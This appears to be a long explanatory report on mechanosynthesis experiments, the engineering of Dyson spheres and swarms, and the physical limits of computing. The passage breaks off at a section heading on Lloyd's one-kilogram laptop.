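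The molecules are also the chemical tools. Each has a body of adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with germanium in place of one carbon. Three legs ending in oxygen fix the cage to the wafer. A pair of carbon atoms stands on the germanium, capped by an iodine atom that keeps the pair from reacting too early. Some molecules land badly, but the operator can recognise them from the images they produce and avoid them. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a CBN researcher, describes earlier tools that carried a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

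*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, a preprint by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues dated 27 May 2026, describes placing one carbon pair on a hydrogen-covered chip at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero. The operator first uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a shallow trough in the surface. Then, away from the building site, the operator uses a higher voltage to strip the iodine from a tool, exposing the reactive end of its carbon pair.

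Once the tool is back beneath the two dangling bonds, the operator turns off the voltage so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction. The chip moves towards the tool and back repeatedly, 0.05 nm further each time, and the operator takes a picture after each approach. A change in the picture means something has reacted. The operator then inspects the result with a second, unused molecule.

The team's simulations suggest that the free end of the carbon pair bonds to one of the silicon atoms as the chip approaches. As the chip withdraws, the carbon-germanium bond breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom. Bond strengths alone would not have been enough to predict that the carbon would end up on the chip, as it nearly always did in the experiments. The calculated values are almost equal, at 5.200 electronvolts for carbon to germanium and 5.139 for carbon to silicon,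 and the small difference favours the carbon staying on the tool.

### What the 2026 experiments achieved

Cowie and colleagues arranged nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X, using a fresh tool for each pair. They also bonded a new pair to one already in place, forming a four-carbon chain attached to the silicon, a structure nobody had reported before. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at low temperature.

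Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) followed in June with *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, which covers work on bare silicon. The table gives the success rates from both preprints.

| Operation | Surface and temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-covered, 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-covered, 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
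| Extend one pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered, 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend its neighbour to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered, 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Leave a carbon pair on the chip | Bare, 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove silicon with a redesigned tool | Bare, 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove silicon with a redesigned tool | Bare, 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The first four operations, done in order, make two four-carbon chains side by side. At these rates, all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. An approach that changes nothing takes time but doesn't count as a failure, because an attempt ends only when something changes.

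The last of the four operations has the lowest success rate, although with only 32 attempts the true figure could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. The same unwanted product kept appearing during this operation. The team suspects that either the tool or the new carbon bonded to the neighbouring finished chain. This could become a serious problem in solid objects, where almost every site has close neighbours.

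The same tool had a success rate of 93 per cent on hydrogen-covered silicon but only 54 per cent on bare silicon. Every surface atom on bare silicon can react, whereas on hydrogen-covered silicon only the two sites that the operator has opened can. The true difference is larger, because the 54 per cent includes carbon left in any position and the 93 per cent counts only carbon left in the intended one. In many of the other attempts on bare silicon, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Because the results were so unpredictable, Blue and colleagues could string together only about five operations when they wanted a particular arrangement.

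They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been snapping. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K. Even with no failures in that many attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 2 per cent. Some removals also knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it on the surface, so the operator had to go back for it. The team used the tool to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms.

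An earlier CBN paper, from late 2025, described removing single hydrogen atoms by mechanical contact. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic article for readers interested in cryonics, which is preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later.

### Who has checked the results

Both preprints come entirely from CBN. Blue and colleagues declare that the company has filed patents on aspects of the work and hopes to commercialise it. They keep the data private as company property, though academics may request some of it. The Canadian government helped fund both studies.

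As of early October 2026, neither preprint seems to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and no outside laboratory seems to have repeated the experiments. Blue and colleagues used Microsoft Copilot to simulate referees' comments, but this does not replace peer review. Thanabalasingam (2026), also from CBN, presented the inverted microscope at the Canadian physicists' congress in June, in a 15-minute talk called *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*.

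Outsiders most need to check the team's interpretation of its images. An STM responds to electrons and doesn't directly identify elements, so the team must infer that a given mark is carbon. It compares the mark with simulated images, rules out known defects and observes how the tool's imaging changes once it has lost its load. For the carbon pair, the evidence agrees well, but part of it is that CBN chemists made the same structure from acetylene gas, and the manuscript on that work is still in preparation. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution.

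### From eighteen atoms to a milligram

If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time and no one corrects mistakes, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent. For a million-step part to come out right half the time, the failure rate per step would have to fall from 7 in a hundred to about 7 in ten million.

Error correction makes this far less daunting. If the operator could see and undo every failure, each step would take only about 1.08 attempts on average. Only failures that go unnoticed or can't be undone matter. Even at today's 93 per cent success rate, a million-step part would come out right half the time if inspection and repair left no more than one failure in 100,000 uncorrected.

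CBN's microscope can inspect each site between steps, and some failures look repairable. For example, the tool sometimes takes a hydrogen atom from the wrong place, and researchers in hydrogen lithography can already put a single hydrogen atom back. Fetching the loose silicon atoms was also a simple repair. But neither preprint describes removing a misplaced carbon pair.

Speed is a bigger problem. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, or 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A microscope that placed one pair every second, without stopping to take images, would need about 800 billion years to place them all, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Finishing in a day would take 290 trillion tools at that rate, or 290 million if each performed the million operations a second that Drexler proposed.

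If each building site were 5 nm square, 290 trillion would fit on about 70 square centimetres, roughly the area of a palm. But every site would need a loaded tool exactly opposite it, and CBN's tools land at random. The surfaces holding the tools and the sites would also have to stay parallel to within a fraction of a nanometre across their whole width, because bonds form only at very short range.

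Parallel operation also makes errors harder to correct. An operator with one microscope can stop and repair a bad site. On a chip that moved as a single block, retrying one site would also press every other site against its tool. Each site or small group of sites would therefore need its own drive and sensor, which amounts to most of the machinery in Drexler's factory.

The tools would also have to be reusable. A CBN tool works once and weighs about twenty times as much as the carbon it delivers. The Nanofactory Collaboration has calculated reactions for recharging its proposed tools, but neither CBN preprint reports recharging a tool.

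The yields may not hold in a warm factory. In the simple spring model of a molecular arm, thermal motion at 4 K is about a ninth of what it is at room temperature. Cold also slows unwanted reactions and keeps atoms from wandering across the surface.

### The sceptical case

Three years before these results, the field looked nearly dead. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed it in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titled after Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a hostile AI could kill everyone with microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to achieve large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications on its list were theoretical. Only one experimental group had joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham.

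Moriarty explained by email what had gone wrong. His group started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond but got only a few poor images, so the detailed calculations about tools for diamond were of little use to them. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also took a lot of work to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C. The group turned to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch on its surface.

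In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty says that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. But he told titotal that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was much harder than sliding one about. The review's own guess was that nanofactories, if possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research.

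Some of the review is now out of date. It called the research "fairly dead", but work had continued in private. According to a researcher's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Nanofactory Corporation was already active in 2008, and Canadian Bank Note, CBN's parent company, bought it in 2017. titotal described depositing a single carbon pair as having proved too hard, but it now works more than nine times in ten if CBN's results hold up. CBN has also got round Moriarty's problem with tips, because the operator can leave a spoiled tool and use the next one. A chain of four carbon atoms is arguably a very rudimentary three-dimensional structure, although it is nowhere near a machine part.

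Diamond remains difficult. In a plan on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the Nanofactory Collaboration's key early milestone was to place carbon on a diamond surface within five years, for about $5 million. CBN has instead placed carbon on silicon. The review also describes simulations of an earlier tool in which two loaded tools fused on contact or pulled hydrogen from each other. CBN keeps its tools far apart and uncaps each one just before use, but that would be difficult in a factory with millions of tools packed together. The 60-year guess depended mostly on how much engineering would remain after the first carbon pair, so the new results justify shortening it only modestly.

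Biostasis considers the experiments substantial support for Drexler against Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections. Drexler already had the stronger argument there, so the results matter more for Smalley's later suspicion that very few reactions would work reliably under mechanical control. CBN now has evidence for four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, bonding carbon to silicon and bonding carbon to carbon. These fall well short of the self-sufficient set of reactions that a factory would need.

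### The route through proteins and DNA

The alternative to scanning probes is to begin with soft biological machines and use them to build stiffer ones. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, said he thought this approach was more promising.

The great advantage of proteins is that so many can work at once. A gram of a medium-sized protein contains about 10¹⁹ molecules. If each could place just two carbon pairs, together they would make a milligram of material, which would take a single microscope 800 billion years. No protein can do this yet, and the wobble of a protein arm remains an obstacle.

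Drexler's 1981 proposal depended on designing proteins, which proved extremely hard because for decades nobody could reliably predict what shape a new protein chain would fold into. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that deep learning has removed this obstacle. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other systems propose new proteins with a desired shape.

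He is right about protein design, but it was only the first obstacle on this route. A protein with the right shape would also have to grip a reactive molecule, hold it at the correct angle, and release it on command. Many such proteins would then have to work together as one device. Snodin wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet demonstrated positional assembly with protein structures, which may be the first step.

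The next step would be to build with something stiffer than protein. One candidate is the spiroligomer, a chain in which two bonds join each unit to the next, so it keeps its shape without folding. Machines made of such materials would then have to make still stiffer materials, and the work would eventually have to move out of water. Drexler himself says the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several generations of materials and devices.

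DNA could supply the frame. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long strand into a chosen shape, and researchers have made boxes, spheres and flasks this way. One team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British team has come closer to assembly with a different kind of molecule, a small arm that picks up a cargo, carries it to another site and releases it. Changes in the acidity of the solution drive all the arms in it at once, which suits making many copies of one product but gives no way to correct a single arm that has failed.

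titotal doubts that any of this helps with the chemistry of stiff materials. Why should a wobbly biological machine hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does? It wouldn't, and the case for it rests on the numbers. The doubt still has force, because two reactive tools would stick together whatever was holding them.

Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck at each later stage and AI to determine how fast progress goes. This forecast is less certain than his claim about proteins. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years filling. No comparable archive exists for spiroligomer machines or reactive tools in a vacuum, so researchers would have to do many experiments before an AI system could learn in the same way.

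### A forecast from 2022

Snodin also gave advanced nanotechnology a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, though he called the figure "very made up and not stable". He defined the term strictly, as nanoscale machinery that makes a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and takes three days or less to produce its own weight in them.

Snodin estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance that the technology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. He put the chance that it would arrive by then with AI coming first at about 3 per cent, the product of a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is feasible at all, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then deliver it in time.

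His median date, if the technology is feasible, was 2110. He guessed that researchers had come about 10 per cent of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another three centuries, so reaching it by 2110 would require faster progress.

Snodin expected a long and visible period of development. He thought that if technical work proved him wrong, the most likely reason might be unexpectedly fast progress with scanning probes, and CBN's results are a modest step in that direction. His forecast depends far more on assumptions about AI. Replacing his 16 per cent with 50 would raise the AI part of the forecast from 3 per cent to 10. That calculation keeps his estimate of a 40 per cent chance that AI would complete the development by 2040, for which he offered no detailed argument.

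## Dyson spheres: energy, material and stability

A Dyson sphere needs no new chemistry, because its collectors could be sheets of ordinary metal. A single collector would be no harder to build than a satellite. The difficulties come from the number of collectors, the heat they give off and the risk that they will collide.

### Shell, swarm and bubble

The bubble is a third kind of Dyson sphere, besides the solid shell and the orbiting swarm. Its collectors are separate, like the swarm's, but they don't orbit. Each stays in place because the pressure of starlight pushes it outward as hard as the star's gravity pulls it inward.

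Dyson meant the swarm, though his paper gives a thickness for a shell. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, or a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought such a layer could be comfortable to live in and hold all the machinery for using the sunlight. The material would still have to be in separate objects, for two reasons.

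The first is strength. A shell that doesn't orbit has to hold itself up, as a dome does, with every part squeezed between its neighbours. The squeezing stress is

P = GMρ/2r

where G is the gravitational constant, M the star's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the shell's radius. Thickness drops out of the formula because a thicker shell is heavier in the same proportion as it is stronger. For steel at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the stress is about 3.5 × 10¹² newtons per square metre. Readers' notes on Dyson's paper estimate that even perfectly aligned chemical bonds could bear only about 10¹¹. Spinning the shell would help at the equator but not at the poles.

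The second reason is that the shell would drift. A star exerts no net pull on a hollow sphere around it, wherever the star is inside the sphere. A meteor strike would therefore set the shell moving, and nothing would stop it before it hit the star. *Engineering the implausible?* (von Hippel, 2025) describes a calculation suggesting that the gravity of a second star could hold a shell or a ring in place. The Sun has no companion star, and a shell that stayed in place would still have to bear the stress.

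### How much power the Sun gives off

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The percentage given in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* implies that humanity uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times larger, so one second of it would supply humanity at that rate for about 660,000 years.

The Sun's output is the mark of Type II on Kardashev's scale, which also has a Type I for a planet's worth of power and a Type III for a galaxy's. Strictly, as Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, points out, Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they put into broadcasting, and the looser sense came later. Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale:

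K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10

with the power P in watts. Humanity's total comes to K = 0.73 and the Sun's to 2.06. The scale is logarithmic, so a gap that looks modest on it conceals a factor of 20 trillion.

Few purposes would need the star's whole output. A swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would supply 20 million times the power humanity uses now. This is one reason, apart from strength, to prefer a swarm to a shell. A swarm is useful from its first collector, and its owners can stop adding to it at any time.

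### Why heat fixes the size

Nearly all the sunlight a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Motors and computers give off heat as they run, and a battery only delays this until someone uses the charge. Energy can also leave as a radio beam or in the motion of a launched spacecraft, but a sphere that uses its energy locally has to radiate as much as it absorbs. The lightest possible swarm, with a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, would warm by about 2,000 degrees every second if it absorbed all the Sun's light and radiated nothing.

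A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A sphere of radius R that radiates the Sun's whole output L from its outer surface therefore satisfies

L = 4πR²σT⁴

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, each square metre of the sphere radiates 459 watts. Dividing the Sun's output by this figure gives the sphere's area, which corresponds to a radius of 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 AU (an astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A sphere with a radius of 1 AU would be at 394 K, about 120 °C, and one at Mercury's distance would be at about 630 K, hot enough to melt lead. Dyson's choice of 2 AU gives 279 K, a few degrees above freezing.

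The calculation counts only the outer surface because heat radiated inward lands on another collector. A single panel at 1 AU can cool from both faces and settles at about 330 K. As the swarm fills in around it, heat from other collectors offsets the heat its inward face radiates, and the panel warms by about 60 degrees. Designers of a full swarm therefore could not rely only on tests of a single collector in isolation.

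The radius grows as 1/T², so halving the temperature takes four times the radius and sixteen times the area. A lower temperature helps computing, because the minimum heat per erased bit falls with temperature, but the larger area needs more material. The collectors and the radiators can be in different places, however. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors very close to the star that send power to distant factories, which then get rid of the heat. The formula then sets the area of the radiators, and the collectors can be as close to the star as their materials allow.

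### How much material it takes

The bubble sets the lower limit on mass. Sunlight at distance r carries L/4πr² watts per square metre, and it pushes on a perfect mirror with twice that figure divided by the speed of light, c. Gravity pulls on the same square metre with a force of GMs/r², where s is the mirror's mass per square metre. The two forces balance when

s = L/(2πGMc)

The distance cancels, so a mirror that floats at one distance from a star floats at any other. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) gives the required mass for a mirror near the Sun as 1.53 grams per square metre, about a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. A black collector absorbs light instead of reflecting it, so it receives half the push and must weigh half as much, 0.77 grams per square metre. Sunlight would blow away anything lighter, so this is roughly the minimum for an orbiting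 collector too. A sphere 1 AU in radius has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so the lightest complete set of absorbers would weigh about 2 × 10²⁰ kg.

Very thin metal film would be light enough to float on sunlight. McInnes cites Drexler's 1979 master's thesis, which predates Drexler's work on nanotechnology, as showing that aluminium film stays reflective down to a thickness of 15 nanometres. Film that thin weighs 0.04 grams per square metre. Nearly all the weight would be in the struts, wiring, steering and whatever turns the light into useful power. The solar panels on present spacecraft weigh about a kilogram per square metre, a thousand times too much to float. A full sphere of them at 1 AU would take most of the mass of Mercury.

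Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, also take their material from Mercury. They spread half the planet's mass over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which allows 3.9 kg per square metre. This is generous, equal to a layer of solid iron half a millimetre thick, and they expect the reflectors to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a framework of struts.

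| Design | Distance | Mass per square metre | Total mass | Compared with Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitable layer | 2 AU | 2,000 kg | 2 × 10²⁷ kg | 6,000 times |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance | 0.39 AU | 3.9 kg | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | 1/2 |
| Iron film, 0.001 mm, without struts | 0.39 AU | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg | 1/1,000 |
| Floating mirrors | 1 AU | 1.5 g | 4.3 × 10²⁰ kg | 1/770 |
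| Floating absorbers | 1 AU | 0.77 g | 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg | 1/1,500 |

Dyson's design is ten million times heavier than the lightest one because it was meant to house a population, while the others only collect light. People who say that a Dyson sphere would or would not use up the planets have usually assumed one of these designs without saying so.

### Taking Mercury apart

Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in iron and small enough to dismantle. Pulling it apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 79 minutes, but would take 800 years to emit enough to dismantle Jupiter. The Sun's whole output would not be available at first, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a few solar collectors and using their energy to mine material for more.

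The first step is to build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mass drivers, long electromagnetic tracks that launch material off the planet. Factories turn the material into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight striking a collector reaches Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material. They also assume that half of the launched material is fit for collectors, and that processing it and putting the collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

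Under these assumptions, a collector can power the lifting of enough material to replace itself in less than three days. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. A third of that is delivered as power, and a tenth of the power is used for lifting, which comes to 300 watts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so 300 watts can lift roughly a tonne in a year. Half of that material becomes collectors at 3.9 kg per square metre, which makes 135 square metres of new collector a year.

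It then waits five years for the replacement to start work. The collectors that switch on today are the ones that the smaller fleet of five years ago launched. If the fleet grows by a factor of eʳᵗ in t years, that older fleet was smaller by a factor of e⁻⁵ʳ, so the growth rate has to satisfy

r = 135 × e⁻⁵ʳ

The solution is r = 0.98 per year, a doubling time of about eight and a half months. Growing from one square kilometre to the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres of a full sphere takes about 55 doublings, or 39 years at that steady rate.

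In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would still need five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. The simulation's answer is close to the simple formula's, considering that the formula ignores the weakening of Mercury's gravity as the planet shrinks.

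The doubling time is much more sensitive to how long it takes to turn rock into a working collector than to how productive the collectors are. Under the formula, making the collectors ten times less productive would raise the doubling time only from eight and a half months to thirteen and a half, while doubling the processing time to ten years would raise it to fifteen. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works. They are right about efficiency, but for the processing time they assume a round figure of five years and give no design to support it.

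The loop depends on automation. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task that people can, including building more factories. In support, they cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory. They add that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great expense but with no fundamental technical barrier. That is plausible for the first square kilometre, but no one has ever built an industry that makes all its own parts without people, and the plan needs one that runs for decades in a vacuum near the Sun.

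The plan doesn't require atomically precise manufacturing. The collectors are conventional metal, the launchers are electromagnetic, and heat engines or solar cells convert the light. A nanofactory might shorten the processing. If it cut the five years to one, the same formula would give a doubling time of ten weeks and a finished swarm in about eleven years.

### Mercury would melt first

Heat is a serious objection to the 31-year figure. Towards the end, the collectors would send a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury, where much of it would turn into heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a post on a personal blog, calculates that if all the Sun's power arrived and became heat, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant solid identified in the post melts at about 4,000 K.

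Suppose that each joule of lifting work also leaves one joule of heat in the ground. Mercury kept at 1,000 K can radiate only 4 × 10¹⁸ watts, and at that rate removing the whole planet takes about 13,000 years. At 2,000 K it takes about 840 years, and at 4,000 K about 50, but the launchers would melt at that temperature. The post considers floating tungsten barges on a sea of lava, pumping heat into the core and smashing Ceres into the planet, and is pessimistic about most of these options. The core could absorb the heat only briefly, because at full power the whole planet would warm by more than a degree a second. Smelting in orbit would help, since less of the heat would reach the ground.

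The post also raises a better answer, which is to use less of Mercury. A complete sphere of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would need only a thousandth of the planet's mass. Lifting that much at 1,000 K would take about 22 years, under the same assumption about heat. Another possible source is the asteroid belt, which contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, roughly ten times what the lightest swarm at 1 AU needs, in pieces that cool easily because they are small and far apart. The heat objection therefore rules out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but it only slightly weakens the case for building a swarm within a human lifetime, provided that engineers can make collectors hundreds of times lighter than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed.

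### Keeping the collectors apart

Collectors in a finished swarm would be at risk of colliding. They have to cover the Sun from every direction, so their orbits would be tilted at every angle and would cross. Two that collide at 1 AU may have a relative speed of 30 km/s.

Lacki works out what happens if nobody steers. In a swarm of randomly tilted orbits, the average time before a given collector is hit is roughly

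t ≈ T/(2πF)

where T is the length of one orbit and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at 1 AU, this comes to 0.16 years, or about 58 days. The swarm as a whole dies much sooner. With billions of collectors, some collide almost at once, and every collision sprays out fragments that go on to hit others. At 30 km/s, a fragment has enough energy to shatter about 4,500 times its own mass, using the strength that Lacki assumes for the collectors. He estimates that the cascade would grind a complete swarm down in 0.0063 years, which is a little over two days.

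The builders could put the collectors into orderly belts whose orbits, like those of the planets, never cross. Lacki finds that this order lowers the speed of collisions but does not delay the first one if enough randomness remains for collisions to happen at all. The belts would also need upkeep to stay orderly. The pull of planets would make orbits cross within some millions of years, and sunlight absorbed on one side of a collector and re-emitted on another would slowly push it off course.

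Armstrong and Sandberg called collisions a minor difficulty, because collectors with so much power can easily correct their courses. Lacki's figures don't refute this, since they describe a swarm whose guidance has failed. But a working swarm would need guidance that never fails widely for even a day or two, over as many centuries as its owners want it to last, and a way to catch the fragments from the failures that do occur. No one has shown how to do this. Modest swarms are much safer, because the time to a collision is inversely proportional to the coverage. For a swarm that intercepts a millionth of the Sun's light, the 58 days become about 160,000 years.

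A bubble avoids crossing orbits because its mirrors do not orbit, but nothing holds them in place either. Light pressure and gravity both fall off with the square of the distance from the Sun, so a mirror in balance at one distance is in balance at every distance, and the slightest push sets it drifting. Close to the Sun, the balance becomes unstable because the Sun is no longer effectively a point of light.

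McInnes shows that a dense cloud of mirrors can avoid this problem. Mirrors nearer the Sun partly shade those farther out. A mirror that drifts outward enters deeper shade, so the push of sunlight weakens and gravity draws it back, while one that drifts inward meets stronger light and is pushed out again. The cloud's own gravity also helps. The gradual brightening of the Sun would blow an ordinary bubble away, but it would only move a dense one outward to a new balance.

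This is a real advance, but the model is simple. It treats only small disturbances and includes no damping, so a mirror knocked out of place keeps swinging about its proper position. McInnes finds that light scattered between mirrors can destabilise the cloud's outer edge, that comets would plough through the cloud, and that heat would limit how near the Sun it could begin. Where the cloud has cut the sunlight to 37 per cent, a mirror can weigh no more than 0.56 grams per square metre, and a collector would receive correspondingly less light. Building a power station that weighs less than a gram per square metre remains the hardest problem.

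A possible compromise between the two uses orbits that McInnes mentions, in which light pressure holds the collectors above or below the plane through the star. Their paths can then be stacked in parallel and need not cross. These orbits would also require very light collectors.

### What infrared searches have found

At 300 K, the infrared glow that Dyson proposed looking for would peak at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. He noted that the Earth's atmosphere lets through wavelengths between 8 and 12 micrometres, so astronomers could start looking with telescopes they already had.

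No search has confirmed a Dyson sphere. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), by the physicist Richard Carrigan, describes the best known early search, which used data from the infrared satellite IRAS to look for objects whose spectrum matched a complete or partial sphere. According to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), the data covered 96 per cent of the sky and some 250,000 sources, and the search covered temperatures from 100 to 600 K. Few candidates survived and all were ambiguous, largely because old stars wrapped in dust look much the same. In 2024 a team led by Matías Suazo picked seven candidates out of about five million stars, and other astronomers soon suggested that dusty background galaxies accounted for at least some of them.

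That is weak evidence about whether one could be built. There may be no other civilisation near enough to see, or others may have had no use for so much power. If Lacki is right, an abandoned swarm would also vanish almost at once by astronomical standards, so a search could find only swarms that are still maintained. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose looking for dust from ruined swarms instead. Grains could drift between the stars and settle on the Moon, and finding none in a cubic metre of lunar soil would show that Sun-like stars typically shed no more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of lasting artificial debris.

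The apparent absence of Dyson spheres does count against the combined belief that technological civilisations are common and that they readily build and maintain such spheres. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the easier it is to use a star's power and spread, the stranger it is that nobody seems to have done so. They leave open which of the beliefs is wrong.

### Solar-powered computing in orbit

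Companies now propose to put data centres in space, in orbits with constant sunlight, and some describe this as the start of a Dyson swarm. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) puts humanity's existing solar power in space at about K = 0.14 on the Kardashev scale. By Sagan's formula, that is 25 million watts, the output of a small power station.

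In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and called the project a first step towards a Type II civilisation. The company estimates that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts every year. That is 4,000 times all the power in orbit in 2023 and about half a per cent of what humanity uses on the ground, but less than a quadrillionth of what the Sun emits. Matching the Sun would take nearly four quadrillion years at that rate, or about 52 years if the total doubled every year.

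Rockets from Earth could not keep up such doubling for long, because the material would run out. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, using even a quarter of the Sun's output for computing would take about 10²⁴ kg of satellites, or three times the mass of Mercury. Lower estimates of the material a swarm needs are based on foil collectors, which carry no computers.

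## Computronium: the physical limits of computing

What counts as computronium depends on what is scarce. If matter is limited but power is not, the best machine performs as many operations per second as possible with each kilogram, which makes it extremely hot. If energy is limited, the best machine gets as many operations as possible from each joule by computing slowly at a low temperature. The best size depends on the problem. A machine should be small if each step depends on the one before, so that signals have little distance to travel, but it can be as large as a planetary system if the problem splits into independent parts. Compressing a machine shortens its delays but reduces the number of bits it can hold.

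Computronium also differs from similar technologies. Programmable matter, such as the CAM-8 machine, only has to follow whatever rule its users load, and may do so slowly and inefficiently. A faster chip improves on the last one but can still be thousands of times less efficient than physics allows. In a Matrioshka brain, each shell of computers runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, and the shells could be made of computronium or ordinary chips.

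### Limits on heat, speed and memory

The Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least heat that a computer at temperature T releases when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Erasure requires energy because two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. If a computer sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases must be preserved elsewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

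The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation had to dissipate this minimum energy, and that Landauer corrected him. The operation NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, because anyone who knows the output can work out the input. AND gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. AND therefore loses information, and a computer that discards the inputs has to dissipate energy.

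The Margolus-Levitin limit bounds speed. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The number of operations a second is therefore at most

2E/πħ

A computer can perform up to 6 × 10³³ operations a second for each joule of energy held in the parts that do the switching. Computing doesn't use this energy up, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy that leaves as heat. Dividing the same energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion.

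The Bekenstein bound, from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information fits in a region. A system of total energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits. Here E includes the energy locked up in mass, and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole would reach it.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

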